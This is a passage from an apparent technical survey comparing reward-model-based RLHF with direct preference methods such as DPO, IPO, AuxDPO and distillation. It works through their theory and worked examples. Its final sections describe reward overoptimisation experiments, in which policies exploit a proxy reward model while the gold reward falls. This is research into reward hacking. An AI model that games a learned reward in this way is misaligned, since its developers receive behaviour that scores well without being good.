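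Zhang and Ying (2024), in *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, add that developers have no true reward to check the fitted one against. Several reward functions may also fit the same limited set of judgements, and some of them may make it hard for a policy to learn good behaviour.

Another argument comes from information theory. The data processing inequality states that a calculation on data cannot add information about whatever produced the data. If D is the set of comparisons and I measures the information that one quantity carries about another, then

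I(r*; r̂) ≤ I(r*; D).

The fitted reward r̂ therefore cannot contain more information about the true reward than the comparisons do, and it can contain less. For example, three wins out of four and 75 wins out of 100 both give a reward gap of 1.10, although the second result is much stronger evidence. The new responses that the policy writes in the second stage add no information about preferences, because the reward model scores them rather than a person.

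Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, present this argument as a puzzle, because two-stage training often does better in practice. The inequality limits what any method could learn from a given dataset, including direct training, which uses the same comparisons. It does not show which method learns the most. Swamy and colleagues prove that two-stage and direct training lead to the same policy under ideal conditions, one of which is that the reward models and the policies can express exactly the same reward functions.

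### What the reward model costs

In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) described two-stage training as complex and often unstable, and introduced DPO to replace it with one run of ordinary supervised learning. The usual algorithm for the second stage is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how far each update can move the policy. PPO typically needs four networks: the policy, the reference policy, the reward model and a value function. The value function predicts the typical reward for a prompt, which gives PPO a baseline for judging whether a score of 10 is good or bad for that prompt. Without this baseline, the updates can be very noisy.

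| | Two-stage training with PPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs after the reference policy is ready | 2 | 1 |
| Networks in use while the policy trains | 4 | 2 |
| Batch size in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments | 1,024 new responses | 64 existing comparisons |
| Settings to choose | β, update limit, learning rates | β, learning rate |

At two bytes per parameter, a network with 7 billion parameters takes up 14 gigabytes. Four such networks take up 56 gigabytes and two take up 28, not counting the extra memory needed for training. The saving is proportionally smaller when the reward model is much smaller than the policy, as it was for the largest InstructGPT model. DPO can save even more memory because the responses it trains on are fixed in advance, so developers can calculate the reference policy's probabilities for them once and then remove that policy from memory.

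The extra training run can also be substantial. In an experiment on writing positive film reviews, Rafailov and colleagues trained the reward model for three passes over 150,000 pairs, six for each of 25,000 prompts. PPO then generated new text at every step, which DPO avoids. The batch sizes in the table are for single steps, so they do not give the total saving.

Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, also point to the engineering work that two-stage training requires, such as controlling the length of responses and stopping the policy from exploiting the reward model. DPO still has to be tuned, but Rafailov and colleagues reported good results with almost no tuning of β.

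### Deriving DPO

DPO starts from the policy that two-stage training aims for, which the analysis of reward errors has already derived. For any prompt x and reward function r, it is

π_r(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

The normalising term is

Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β).

Nobody can calculate this sum for a language model, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^470 different responses of 100 tokens. Two-stage training therefore has to approach the optimal policy through reinforcement learning, even though the policy's formula is known.

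Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula around. Solving for the reward, as before, gives

r(x, y) = β log(π_r(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x).

The last term is still unknown, but it depends only on the prompt. In a comparison of two responses to the same prompt, it appears in both rewards and cancels:

r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) = β log(π_r(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log(π_r(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)).

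The reward gap now contains only probabilities that a language model can calculate. The final step is to replace the optimal policy π_r with the policy in training, π_θ, and put the gap into the preference loss:

L_DPO = −log σ(β log(π_θ(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log(π_θ(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x))).

Minimising the average of this loss over the dataset trains the policy without a separate reward model. The quantity β log(π_θ(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) replaces the fitted reward, and Rafailov and colleagues call it the implicit reward. It is positive for responses that training has made more likely and negative for those made less likely. The same substitution works for rankings under the Plackett-Luce model, because Z(x) cancels there too.

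Rafailov and colleagues prove that every reward function matches the implicit reward of exactly one policy, apart from a constant for each prompt. The proof assumes that the reference policy gives every response a positive probability and that the policy can be any distribution. Comparisons cannot determine the constant, so requiring the policy's probabilities to add up to 1 does not limit which preferences implicit rewards can represent.

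For example, suppose a prompt has two responses, each with a reference probability of 50%, and β = 1. If the reward gap is 1.10, the optimal policy gives the better response a probability of 75%. The implicit rewards are log(0.75/0.5) = 0.41 and log(0.25/0.5) = −0.69, which also differ by 1.10.

### The loss for one pair

The following probabilities are made up and much larger than those of real responses. Training starts from a reference policy that is twice as likely to write the rejected response as the preferred one. After some training with β = 0.1, the policy is twice as likely to write the preferred response.

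| | Preferred response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Reference probability | 1% | 2% |
| Policy probability | 3% | 1% |
| Policy probability ÷ reference probability | 3 | 0.5 |
| Implicit reward (0.1 × logarithm of the ratio) | 0.110 | −0.069 |

The implicit reward gap is 0.110 + 0.069 = 0.179. The model's predicted probability of the judge's choice is σ(0.179), or 54.5%, and the loss is −log 0.545, or 0.61. Before training, both ratios were 1, so the gap was zero and the loss was 0.69.

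The gradient of the loss is

−β σ(−Δ) · (∇log π_θ(y_w | x) − ∇log π_θ(y_l | x)),

where Δ is the implicit reward gap. As with a reward model, the weight σ(−Δ) is the probability of the wrong answer, here 45.5%. Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model could break down when they used a simpler method without this weight.

The smaller β is, the more the policy must change to fit the judgements. If judges chose the preferred response 75% of the time, the loss would be lowest at a reward gap of 1.10. With β = 0.1, the policy's odds between the two responses would then have to be 3^10, or about 59,000, times the reference policy's odds. With β = 1, they would have to be only three times as large. Two-stage training with the same reward gap and β has the same target.

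The loss depends on how the two probabilities change relative to each other. It would still be 0.61 if the policy's probabilities were 0.3% and 0.1%, even though the preferred response would then be less likely than before training.

### Which errors remain

DPO removes the separate reward network, the value function and the reinforcement learning. In *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) describe two approximations in two-stage training: it replaces pairwise preferences with a score for each response, and it relies on a reward model to score responses unlike those in its training data. In their account, DPO still makes the first approximation but no longer needs the second.

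Like a reward model, a DPO policy must generalise from the compared responses to everything else it might write, because every update changes parameters that affect all its responses. Errors in this generalisation change the policy directly, and developers have no separate reward score to test first.

DPO still relies on the Bradley-Terry assumption because its derivation puts the implicit reward gap into the same logistic formula. It gives each response a single score, so it cannot represent a cycle of preferences. Pooling comparisons from different judges also causes the same error as in a reward model. In the earlier example of the college-admissions chatbot, 42% of comparisons favoured mentioning the grants, although mentioning them had the higher average value. If the reference policy mentions them half the time and β = 1, DPO trains the chatbot to mention them only 42% of the time.

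Sampling error also remains, because DPO estimates its reward gaps from the same limited set of comparisons. If a pair has only one judgement, the DPO loss keeps falling as the policy's probability of the rejected response approaches zero, whatever the value of β. Identity preference optimization (IPO), a variant that Raheja and Pochhi describe, replaces the logistic loss with (Δ − 1)², which is lowest when the gap Δ is 1, so a single judgement no longer pushes the gap towards infinity.

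Coverage matters because the DPO loss contains only the responses in the dataset. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, each with a reference probability of one third, and judges compare only A with B. These two policies have exactly the same loss:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Policy 2 | 7.5% | 2.5% | 90% |

The comparisons determine how often the policy writes A relative to B, but not how often it writes C. A reward model fitted to the same data could also score C wrongly, but two-stage training calculates its KL penalty on the policy's own responses, so it would at least penalise a large shift towards C.

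Rafailov and colleagues recommend collecting comparisons of responses from the reference policy. When they used a public dataset with responses from an unknown model, they trained a language model to imitate the preferred responses and used it as the reference policy. DPO cannot use prompts without comparisons, so in their summarisation experiment only PPO trained on the extra Reddit posts.

### The assumption about the policy family

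The first step of the derivation requires a policy family that can represent every probability distribution over responses, because the formula for π_r gives the best of all possible policies. Rafailov and colleagues state this assumption in their appendix, where they assume "a general non-parametric policy class". Gopalan and colleagues call such a family tabular, because it is like a table with a separate, freely adjustable probability for each response to each prompt.

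A real language model has billions of parameters but far more possible responses, so it cannot set the probability of each response independently. The policy π_r may therefore lie outside the family of policies the model can represent. If two-stage training optimises perfectly, it finds the policy in the family with the smallest KL(π ‖ π_r), an average over the policy's own responses. DPO finds the policy in the family whose implicit rewards best predict the recorded choices, averaged over the compared pairs. These can be different policies, even with unlimited data and judges who follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Gopalan and colleagues construct a case in which the policy DPO finds has a lower expected true reward than the reference policy.

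This is a form of misspecification in which no policy in the family has r* as its implicit reward. A separate reward network might still be able to represent r*.

### Fresh comparisons without a reward model

Zhang and Ying's zeroth-order policy gradient (ZPG) avoids both the reward model and the formula for the optimal policy. "Zeroth-order" means that the method estimates a slope by comparing values at nearby points, without calculating a derivative. Each update has five steps:

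1. Make a slightly different copy of the policy by moving its parameters a distance μ in a random direction v.
2. Have the two policies produce N pairs of responses.
3. Ask M judges to compare each pair.
4. Convert the share p who prefer the copy's response into an estimated reward gap, log(p/(1 − p)).
5. Average the N gaps and move the parameters along v in proportion to the result, or the opposite way if the average is negative.

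If 550 of 1,000 judges prefer the copy's response, for example, the estimated gap for that pair is log(550/450), or 0.20. The full estimate of the gradient is

(d/μ) · (average gap) · v,

where d is the number of parameters. ZPG limits p to a range that excludes 0 and 1, because a unanimous vote would otherwise give an infinite gap. The perturbation μ cannot be too small either, since dividing by it magnifies any error in the average gap.

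ZPG does not have to predict the quality of responses that nobody has judged, because judges always see responses from the current policy and its copy. It also works with a limited policy family and in settings where the same action can have different outcomes, such as controlling a robot in the wind. DPO's derivation does not cover such settings. But ZPG requires the formula that connects rewards to preferences. With the Bradley-Terry formula, it still misestimates the gap if judges follow another rule or if it pools judges with different tastes.

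The number of judgements is the main obstacle. Zhang and Ying prove that ZPG needs at most on the order of

(d⁸H³/ε⁵) · log(d/ε)

judgements, where H is the number of decisions in each attempt and ε is the permitted squared size of the remaining gradient. Doubling the number of parameters multiplies this limit by more than 256, and halving ε multiplies it by more than 32. Even then, the guarantee is only that small changes to the policy would bring little further improvement. A much better policy may exist elsewhere.

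The limit is probably very pessimistic, but the experiments also used a lot of judgements. Zhang and Ying trained a policy with 100 parameters to move around a grid of 25 squares. Each update used 1,000 pairs and 1,000 simulated judges per pair, or a million judgements. By comparison, InstructGPT's entire set of rankings contained between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs. In a version with a different preference formula, using 100 judges per pair gave about the same final result, though training was less steady.

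*Sign-SZPO* (Zhang and Ying, 2025) removes the need to know the preference formula. Its method takes a majority vote between the policy and its copy, then moves the parameters towards the winner by an amount that does not depend on the size of the win. It assumes only that a larger reward gap makes a preference more likely. Zhang and Ying tested this method and their earlier one, ZPG, on a simulated running robot, with one comparison per update. When the simulated judges switched from the Bradley-Terry formula to a linear one, ZPG's final score fell from 1,734 to 1,346, while the newer method's fell from 1,589 to 1,542. The newer method still assumes that all judges share one true reward, so it too would teach the admissions chatbot to leave out the grants.

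Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026) point out in *SP3O* that zeroth-order methods usually learn more slowly than methods that calculate gradients, especially with large networks. Their method estimates reward gaps from fresh comparisons in the same way, but uses the gaps to weight the ordinary gradient of the policy's probabilities. It can also compare short segments, such as single sentences. They used it to make GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, produce less toxic text, with a toxicity classifier making the comparisons instead of human judges.

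SP3O still needs new judgements throughout training, which limits it to tasks where feedback is easy to get. Assmus and colleagues suggest using a learned preference model to reduce human work, but acknowledge that this model could have the same problems as a reward model.

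## Theory: which route has the larger error

Swamy and colleagues proved that two-stage and direct training reach the same policy under ideal conditions. When one of these conditions fails, one route can have a larger error than the other.

### When both routes reach the same policy

The theorem for DPO has four assumptions:

- **Matching families.** Every function the reward network can represent is also the log-probability of some policy in the policy family, and the reverse.
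- **Exact optimisation.** The reward fit, the reinforcement learning and DPO all reach their optimum.
- **A single optimum.** Each of these problems has one solution. The proof can also handle sets of equally good solutions.
- **A large enough policy family.** The policy with the lowest DPO loss among all possible policies belongs to the family, and so does the best-fitting policy when the reference policy is left out of the loss.

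The proof is short. Both routes minimise the same loss over the same set of functions, so the fitted reward must equal the implicit reward of the DPO policy, apart from a constant for each prompt:

r̂(x, y) = β log(π_DPO(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + c(x).

The second stage then searches for the policy closest to π_ref(y | x) exp(r̂(x, y)/β)/Z(x). Substituting the formula for r̂ shows that this target equals π_DPO. Since π_DPO belongs to the policy family, the second stage can reach it exactly.

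The theorem holds for any number of comparisons and any coverage, and its proof doesn't require the Bradley-Terry model to be true. The two routes therefore make the same errors. For example, suppose two responses are equally good, but three of the four judges who compared them happened to prefer A. With β = 1 and equal reference probabilities, both routes produce A 75% of the time.

Swamy and colleagues need the fourth assumption because they match rewards to log-probabilities, while DPO uses the ratio to the reference policy. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) matches the reward family to the implicit rewards, so the two routes agree without that assumption. Matching is still a strong condition for real networks, because a reward model computes one number from a finished response, whereas a policy's implicit reward is a sum of log-ratios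 over tokens.

### Unlimited data and families that are too small

Shi and colleagues keep exact optimisation, assume unlimited comparisons from judges who follow the Bradley-Terry model, and drop the matching condition. They measure a policy by J, its expected true reward minus the KL penalty. The result depends on whether the reward family contains r* and whether the policy family contains the optimal policy π*.

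| | Policy family contains π* | Policy family too small |
|---|---|---|
| Reward family contains r* | Both routes are optimal | Two-stage training is at least as good |
| Reward family too small | Direct training is at least as good | Either can be better |

One of their examples shows why a small policy family hurts DPO. A prompt has three responses, A, B and C, with true rewards 12, 12 and 0. The reference policy gives each a third, and β = 1. The policy has a single parameter x between −4 and 4, and its probabilities are proportional to

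e^(x/2) for A, e^(−x/2) for B and 1 for C.

The policy can avoid C only by favouring one of A and B over the other. With an accurate reward model, two-stage training does this by moving to x = 4, where the policy produces A 87% of the time, B 2% and C 12%, and J is 9.9. The result is equally good at x = −4, with A and B exchanged. DPO stays at x = 0, where J is 8, because the comparisons of A with C pull x up, those of B with C pull it down by the same amount, and those of A with B pull it towards zero. DPO is trained to reproduce every reward gap, including the zero gap between A and B, but a policy can get a high reward without reproducing that gap.

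Online DPO, which collects new comparisons during training, does not help here. Shi and colleagues tried a sampling method called PILAF, which draws some pairs from the current policy and others from versions of it tilted towards and away from the reference policy. When both families are large enough, PILAF makes the online DPO loss approximate the true objective, but the approximation gets worse as the range of rewards grows. In the three-response example, PILAF still leaves x at zero.

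Applying the same restriction to the reward model instead reverses the result. If the policy can be any distribution but the reward model must score C halfway between A and B, the best fit gives all three responses the same reward, and two-stage training returns the reference policy unchanged. DPO finds the optimal policy, which produces A and B about half the time each. With the same rewards and β, J is 8 for two-stage training and 11.6 for DPO.

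If both families are too small but match, the two routes again produce the same policy, and online DPO can outperform both. With true rewards of 24, 12 and 0 and the one-parameter policy, ordinary DPO settles at x ≈ 1.5, where J is 15.6, while online DPO reaches x = 4, where J is 20.3. As the policy produces A more often, comparisons that include A become more common, and the comparison of B with C, which had kept x low, loses its influence.

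If one family strictly contains the other, either route can produce the better policy, even if it fits the comparisons worse. Shi and colleagues give a case with true rewards 1, 1 and 0 and β = 0.1, in which the only available reward model scores A at 0.1, B at −0.1 and C at 0. This model fits the comparisons worse than DPO's equal rewards, yet it leads to a J of 0.73 against DPO's 0.67 because it happens to make the policy choose C less often. In another case, a larger reward family gives two-stage training a better fit but a worse policy, with a loss of only about 0.000005. These examples prove that either route can do better, but they do not show that the differences are large.

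### How DPO can lower the expected reward

DPO makes no progress in the example with rewards 12, 12 and 0. In Gopalan and colleagues' example, it lowers the expected reward, again with unlimited data and exact optimisation.

Responses A, B and C have true rewards 2, 3 and 1. The reference policy gives each response probability 1/3, so its expected reward is 2. The trained policy has one parameter θ, and its probabilities are proportional to e^θ for A, e^(−θ) for B and 1 for C. Up to a shared constant, the implicit rewards are βθ, −βθ and 0.

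Judges compare A with C far more often than any other pair. The true reward gap between A and C is 2 − 1 = 1, and the implicit gap is βθ, so DPO sets βθ very close to 1. This reproduces the preferences between A and C almost perfectly. But the same parameter controls B, so raising A's implicit reward to 1 lowers B's to −1. The policy now favours A, the second-best response, and B, the best, is less likely than before training.

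With β = 1, the policies are as follows.

| | A (reward 2) | B (reward 3) | C (reward 1) | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 33% | 33% | 33% | 2.00 |
| DPO | 67% | 9% | 24% | 1.85 |
| Two-stage training with the true reward | 9% | 66% | 25% | 2.42 |

Two-stage training with an accurate reward model cannot have this problem. The reference policy belongs to the family and has no KL penalty, so any policy that scores at least as well as the reference policy on the penalised objective has at least as high an expected reward. However, the reward model must be able to represent the rewards 2, 3 and 1. If it had the same single parameter as the policy, the equivalence theorem would apply and two-stage training would fail in the same way.

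The result depends heavily on which pairs judges compare. If they compared all three pairs equally often, DPO would set βθ to about −0.43 and favour B. If the pair A–C makes up more than about 65% of the comparisons and the other two pairs split the rest equally, DPO moves in the wrong direction. Any misspecified Bradley-Terry fit is sensitive to pair frequencies in the same way.

The example also shows that DPO can fail even when the reference policy has good coverage. That policy gives every response a probability of one third, so no other policy can make a response more than three times as likely. Such coverage does not prevent the failure because it does not control how often judges compare each pair.

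### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues propose a remedy, AuxDPO, which adds a trainable number δ for each response. The fitted gap for a comparison becomes the implicit reward gap plus δ_w − δ_l. Without a constraint, these numbers could fit all the preferences and the policy would learn nothing. AuxDPO therefore allows only values of δ that would not change the result of two-stage training.

When β is large, the policy stays near the reference policy, and adding δ to the reward leaves the best policy unchanged if

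E[δ(x, y) ∇log π_ref(y | x)] = 0,

where the average is over prompts and responses from the reference policy, and the gradient is with respect to the policy's parameters. In the example, the gradient is 1 for A, −1 for B and 0 for C, so the constraint is δ_A = δ_B. The true rewards then split into two parts:

(2, 3, 1) = (−0.5, 0.5, 0) + (2.5, 2.5, 1).

The one-parameter policy can represent the (−0.5, 0.5, 0) part, and δ represents the rest. AuxDPO can now fit all three pairs exactly, so how often judges compared each pair does not affect the solution. The solution is βθ = −0.5, which favours B.

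AuxDPO matches two-stage training only approximately. With β = 10, AuxDPO sets θ to −0.05, and the optimum for two-stage training is about −0.053. With β = 1, AuxDPO sets θ to −0.5, and the optimum is about −1.0. AuxDPO still moves θ in the right direction, but its expected reward is 2.20 instead of 2.42. Developers often use β well below 1, where the approximation isn't guaranteed to be accurate.

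For a language model, AuxDPO learns two extra numbers per comparison and replaces the exact constraint with a penalty:

L = −(1/n) Σ log σ(Δ_i + δ_w,i − δ_l,i) + λ ‖(1/2n) Σ (δ_w,i g_w,i + δ_l,i g_l,i)‖².

Here g is the gradient of the response's log-probability under the reference policy, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The sample version differs from the theory because a model usually has far more parameters than the dataset has responses. If the gradients are linearly independent, only δ = 0 satisfies the constraint exactly, and AuxDPO reduces to DPO. The extra numbers in δ can have an effect only because a finite λ allows them to violate the constraint.

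AuxDPO nevertheless scored higher than DPO in tests. Gopalan and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult questions with up to ten answer options. Accuracy was 25.4% before training, 27.1% after DPO, 31.7% after IPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. When they trained on preferences built from MMLU-Pro itself, DPO reached 46.6% and AuxDPO 52.0%. The tests did not include two-stage training, so they do not show whether AuxDPO closes the gap that motivated it.

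### Error rates with limited data

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, compare the routes when the number of comparisons is limited. They assume rewards that are linear in d_R features, and policies whose log-probabilities are linear in d_P features, apart from the normalising term. Both families are large enough. Leaving out constants and coverage factors, the losses from sampling error are

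√(d_R/n) for two-stage training, and d_P/(βn) for DPO.

For d_R = d_P = 100 and β = 0.1, the formulas give:

| Comparisons | Two-stage training | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.32 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 100,000 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

Two-stage training appears to do better with few comparisons and DPO with many. The switch happens at n = d_P²/(β²d_R), so having ten times as many policy features would raise it a hundredfold, for example from 10,000 comparisons to a million. Nika and colleagues expect the policy to need more features than the reward mainly in tasks with a sequence of linked decisions.

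However, the performance measure matters as much as these rates. Nika and colleagues measure the loss in plain expected reward, without subtracting the KL penalty. Both methods optimise the penalised objective, so each has an additional loss of up to

β · KL(π_best ‖ π_ref),

where π_best maximises the plain reward. If the best response has a reference probability of 1%, always writing it has a KL divergence of log 100, or 4.6. With β = 0.1, the additional loss can then be as large as 0.46, more than most of the sampling errors in the table.

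Two-stage training can avoid this loss by setting β to zero in its second stage, because the rate of its sampling error does not depend on β. DPO can't, because its sampling error is divided by β and grows without bound as β approaches zero. Its best β is of order √(d_P/n), which makes its overall error rate √(d_P/n). When each method uses its best β, their error rates differ only through the number of features.

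Shi and colleagues use the penalised objective J instead, since both methods were designed to optimise it. The additional loss then disappears, and so does the apparent difference between 1/√n and 1/n. In the earlier analysis of reward errors, the loss in J was about Var(e)/(2β), which also shrinks as 1/n for two-stage training with good coverage.

The equivalence theorem leads to the same conclusion, because the reward fit and DPO are the same logistic regression when the reward and the policy use the same features and the limits on their parameters match. They then produce the same policy from every dataset, so neither can have a lower error. Shi and colleagues state that both need the same number of comparisons in this linear case. Nika and colleagues' rates are therefore not evidence that DPO gains an advantage from more data alone.

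Nika and colleagues also consider the case where the best linear reward differs from r* by up to ε for some responses. Their bound for two-stage training then gains a term of 2ε, which more data does not remove. The corresponding term for DPO is the smaller of 2ε and a multiple of β times the KL divergence between the best policy in the family and the optimal one. Lowering β as n grows can shrink this term, provided that the divergence stays bounded. This agrees with Shi and colleagues' result for a reward family that is too small.

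Replacing exact optimisation with gradient descent makes less difference. Each step multiplies the remaining error by at most 1 − 1/n in the reward fit and at most 1 − β/n in DPO. Both errors fall exponentially, but with β = 0.1, DPO needs about ten times as many steps for the same guaranteed reduction.

### Why a policy can be harder to learn than a reward

A reward model scores only the finished response. A language model writes one token at a time, so it has to take the rest of the response into account when it chooses each token. Suppose the first token is a and the second is b. Under the optimal policy, the probability of a is proportional to π_ref(a) exp(q(a)/β), where

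q(a) = β log E[exp(r*(a, b)/β)]

and the average is over second tokens b from the reference policy. The function q is a value function, which measures how good the possible continuations are.

For example, suppose one opening leads to a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability, and another always leads to a reward of 0.5. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the first opening against the second by ((e^10 + 1)/2)/e^5, or about 74. A reward model needs to learn only the three final rewards, but DPO also has to learn this factor of 74, which depends on β and the reference policy.

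Shi and colleagues use this difference to construct a task in which reward modelling needs fewer comparisons even though both families are large enough. Each response has two tokens. The reward depends on the first token through d weights s, only k of which are nonzero. It also depends on the second token through a feature that includes m · ψ(a), where ψ(a) is the first token's feature vector and most entries of m are nonzero.

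A reward model adds the two contributions, so it only has to learn the sparse weights s. In the policy, m · ψ(a) is the same for every second token, so it cancels when the second token's probabilities are normalised. The policy has to include this term in the first token's probabilities instead, so it has to learn the dense weights s + m.

The average squared error in the reward gaps then has these rates, leaving out constants:

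| Method | Squared error |
|---|---|
| Reward model, best fit with at most k non-zero weights | k log d / n |
| Reward model with a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights | √(k log d / n) |
| DPO | d / n |

Finding the best fit with k weights requires searching all sets of k features, about 75 million of them for k = 5 and d = 100. The penalised fit is much easier to compute. But the proof that DPO can't do better than d/n needs more than about d² comparisons, and with that many, the penalised method's guarantee is weaker than DPO's. The separation is therefore proved only for the exhaustive search.

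The size of the advantage also depends on how sparse the reward is. Shi and colleagues cite earlier work in which reward models with fixed features needed 4.2% to 7.5% of their weights. With d = 4,096, k is then about 170 to 310, and k log d is about 1,400 to 2,600. Under the formulas, reward modelling's advantage is therefore a factor of only 1.6 to 2.9, ignoring constants.

The task is also artificial because the second token of every compared response repeats the first, the learner already knows the weights for the second token, and the feature list gives the reward model m, so it doesn't have to estimate it. Shi and colleagues' theorem does not extend directly to three or more tokens, although they expect the underlying problem to remain. The result is consistent with the equivalence theorem because the two families no longer match when the reward is limited to k weights.

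In a broader argument of this kind, Swamy and colleagues suggest that neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples, and that judging a response is often simpler than writing one. Reward modelling would then choose from a small set of simple rewards, and the second stage would consider only policies that are optimal for one of them. They prove that two-stage training gives the same result as fitting the comparisons directly over that smaller set of policies, if the second stage loses nothing and the selected policy's implicit reward is also simple. The proof assumes the simple set, so experiments have to test whether real reward models find one. If this explanation is right, the advantage of two-stage training should disappear with enough data, unlike the advantage that comes from a policy family being too small.

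### One-sided judgements

The equivalence theorem also assumes that the loss has a minimum, which is not the case for the typical pair with a single judgement.

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2023) argues that DPO does worse than two-stage training when one response always beats another. If A always beats B, DPO drives the probability of B to zero, however strong the KL penalty is. In two-stage training, regularisation or early stopping usually keeps the reward gap finite, so the KL penalty can still keep some probability on B.

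This advantage comes from regularisation, which direct training can also use. In the earlier example, a penalty of 0.05Δ² kept the reward gap after one win at 1.63. The same penalty on DPO's implicit reward gap would also give 1.63 and, when there are only two responses, the same policy.

Azar and colleagues' solution, IPO, has the policy optimise the probability of winning, which can't exceed 1, instead of the log-odds of a preference. The squared loss for one comparison is (Δ − 1/2)², where Δ is the implicit reward gap. (Raheja and Pochhi write the target as 1 instead of 1/2, which only doubles the scale of β.) If a share p of judges prefers A, the average loss is lowest at Δ = p − 1/2.

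| Judges who prefer A | Gap under DPO | Gap under IPO | Change in the odds under IPO, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.10 | 0.25 | 12 times |
| 90% | 2.20 | 0.40 | 55 times |
| 99% | 4.60 | 0.49 | 134 times |
| 100% | infinite | 0.50 | 148 times |

IPO does not need the Bradley-Terry model, but it barely distinguishes a response that wins 99% of the time from one that always wins. If the Bradley-Terry model is true and the difference between rewards of 4.60 and 9.20 matters, IPO does not converge to the optimal policy for r*, even with unlimited data.

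Changing the target for compared pairs does not solve the earlier problem of responses outside the dataset. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2024) proves that when each response appears in only one comparison, the DPO loss approaches its minimum whenever the rejected responses' probabilities fall to zero fast enough, even if the preferred responses also become very unlikely. Suppose judges compared only A and B, and A won. A policy that writes A 0.01% of the time, B never and an unseen response C 99.99% of the time has a DPO loss of zero, even if C is nonsense.

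Their alternative combines the two routes. Developers first train a reward model, then fit the policy's implicit reward gap to the reward model's gap with a squared loss:

(β log(π(y₁ | x)/π_ref(y₁ | x)) − β log(π(y₂ | x)/π_ref(y₂ | x)) − (r̂(x, y₁) − r̂(x, y₂)))².

This method, reward model distillation, needs no reinforcement learning. The target is finite whenever the reward model's gap is finite. The pairs need no human judgements, so developers can include responses like C. If the pairs cover all responses and the policy can be any distribution, the best policy is the one that two-stage training would reach with the same reward model.

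Distillation therefore also inherits that reward model's errors. If the reward model overrates C, the policy learns to write C too often. To reduce this risk, Fisch and colleagues also train against a set of plausible reward models instead of one, a form of pessimism. This protects the policy only if at least one model in the set is close to the true preferences.

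## Experiments where the true reward is known

Nobody can observe a person's true reward, so a reward model fitted to human judgements is hard to check. Researchers avoid this problem by replacing the human judge with a large reward model, called the gold model, and treating its scores as the true reward. They train a smaller reward model on the gold model's labels for pairs of responses, then optimise a policy against the smaller model. Both models score the policy's responses, so the researchers can measure the reward error directly and track it as optimisation continues.

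### How the gold reward rises and falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton introduced this design at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Their gold model was InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model. They generated 100,000 comparisons, held back 10% for testing, and fitted reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. In every comparison, they labeled the response with the higher gold reward as preferred, so the labels contained no random errors.

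They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy in two ways. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest fitted reward. PPO trains the policy itself, and most of their PPO runs had no KL penalty. In both cases the fitted reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose and then fell.

The KL divergence from the initial policy measures how far optimisation has gone. For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n. With d as its square root, the average gold reward followed these curves:

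R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n,

R = d(α − β log d) for PPO.

The gold reward is scaled to have a variance of 1, with the initial policy at zero. The constant α describes the initial gain, and β describes how quickly further optimisation turns it into a loss. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. The PPO formula cannot hold for very small d, because its slope at zero is infinite.

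For a worked example, take best-of-n with α = 1 and β = 0.25, values chosen for easy arithmetic.

| n | KL divergence | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 150 | 4.02 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The curve peaks where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero, which is at d = α/(2β) = 2. Its height there is α²/(4β) = 1. Most of the gain comes from the first 16 samples, and going from 150 samples to 60,000 loses a third of the gain.

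The PPO curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), with height βd. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.2, the gold reward peaks at 1.48 at a KL divergence of 55 and falls to 0.99 at 200. PPO generally needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same stage of optimisation, so KL divergence is not a comparable measure of optimisation across the two methods. The methods looked more alike when the researchers plotted the gold reward against the fitted reward.

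Larger reward models did better. For PPO, α was about the same at every size, while β fell smoothly as the reward model grew. Small changes in β have a large effect. In the example, lowering β from 0.2 to 0.18 raises the peak from 1.48 to 1.86 and moves it from a KL divergence of 55 to 106.

More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. With fewer, reward models of every size predicted held-out choices hardly better than chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.684, compared with 0.693 for guessing. Training once on 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655.

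### Why the gold reward falls

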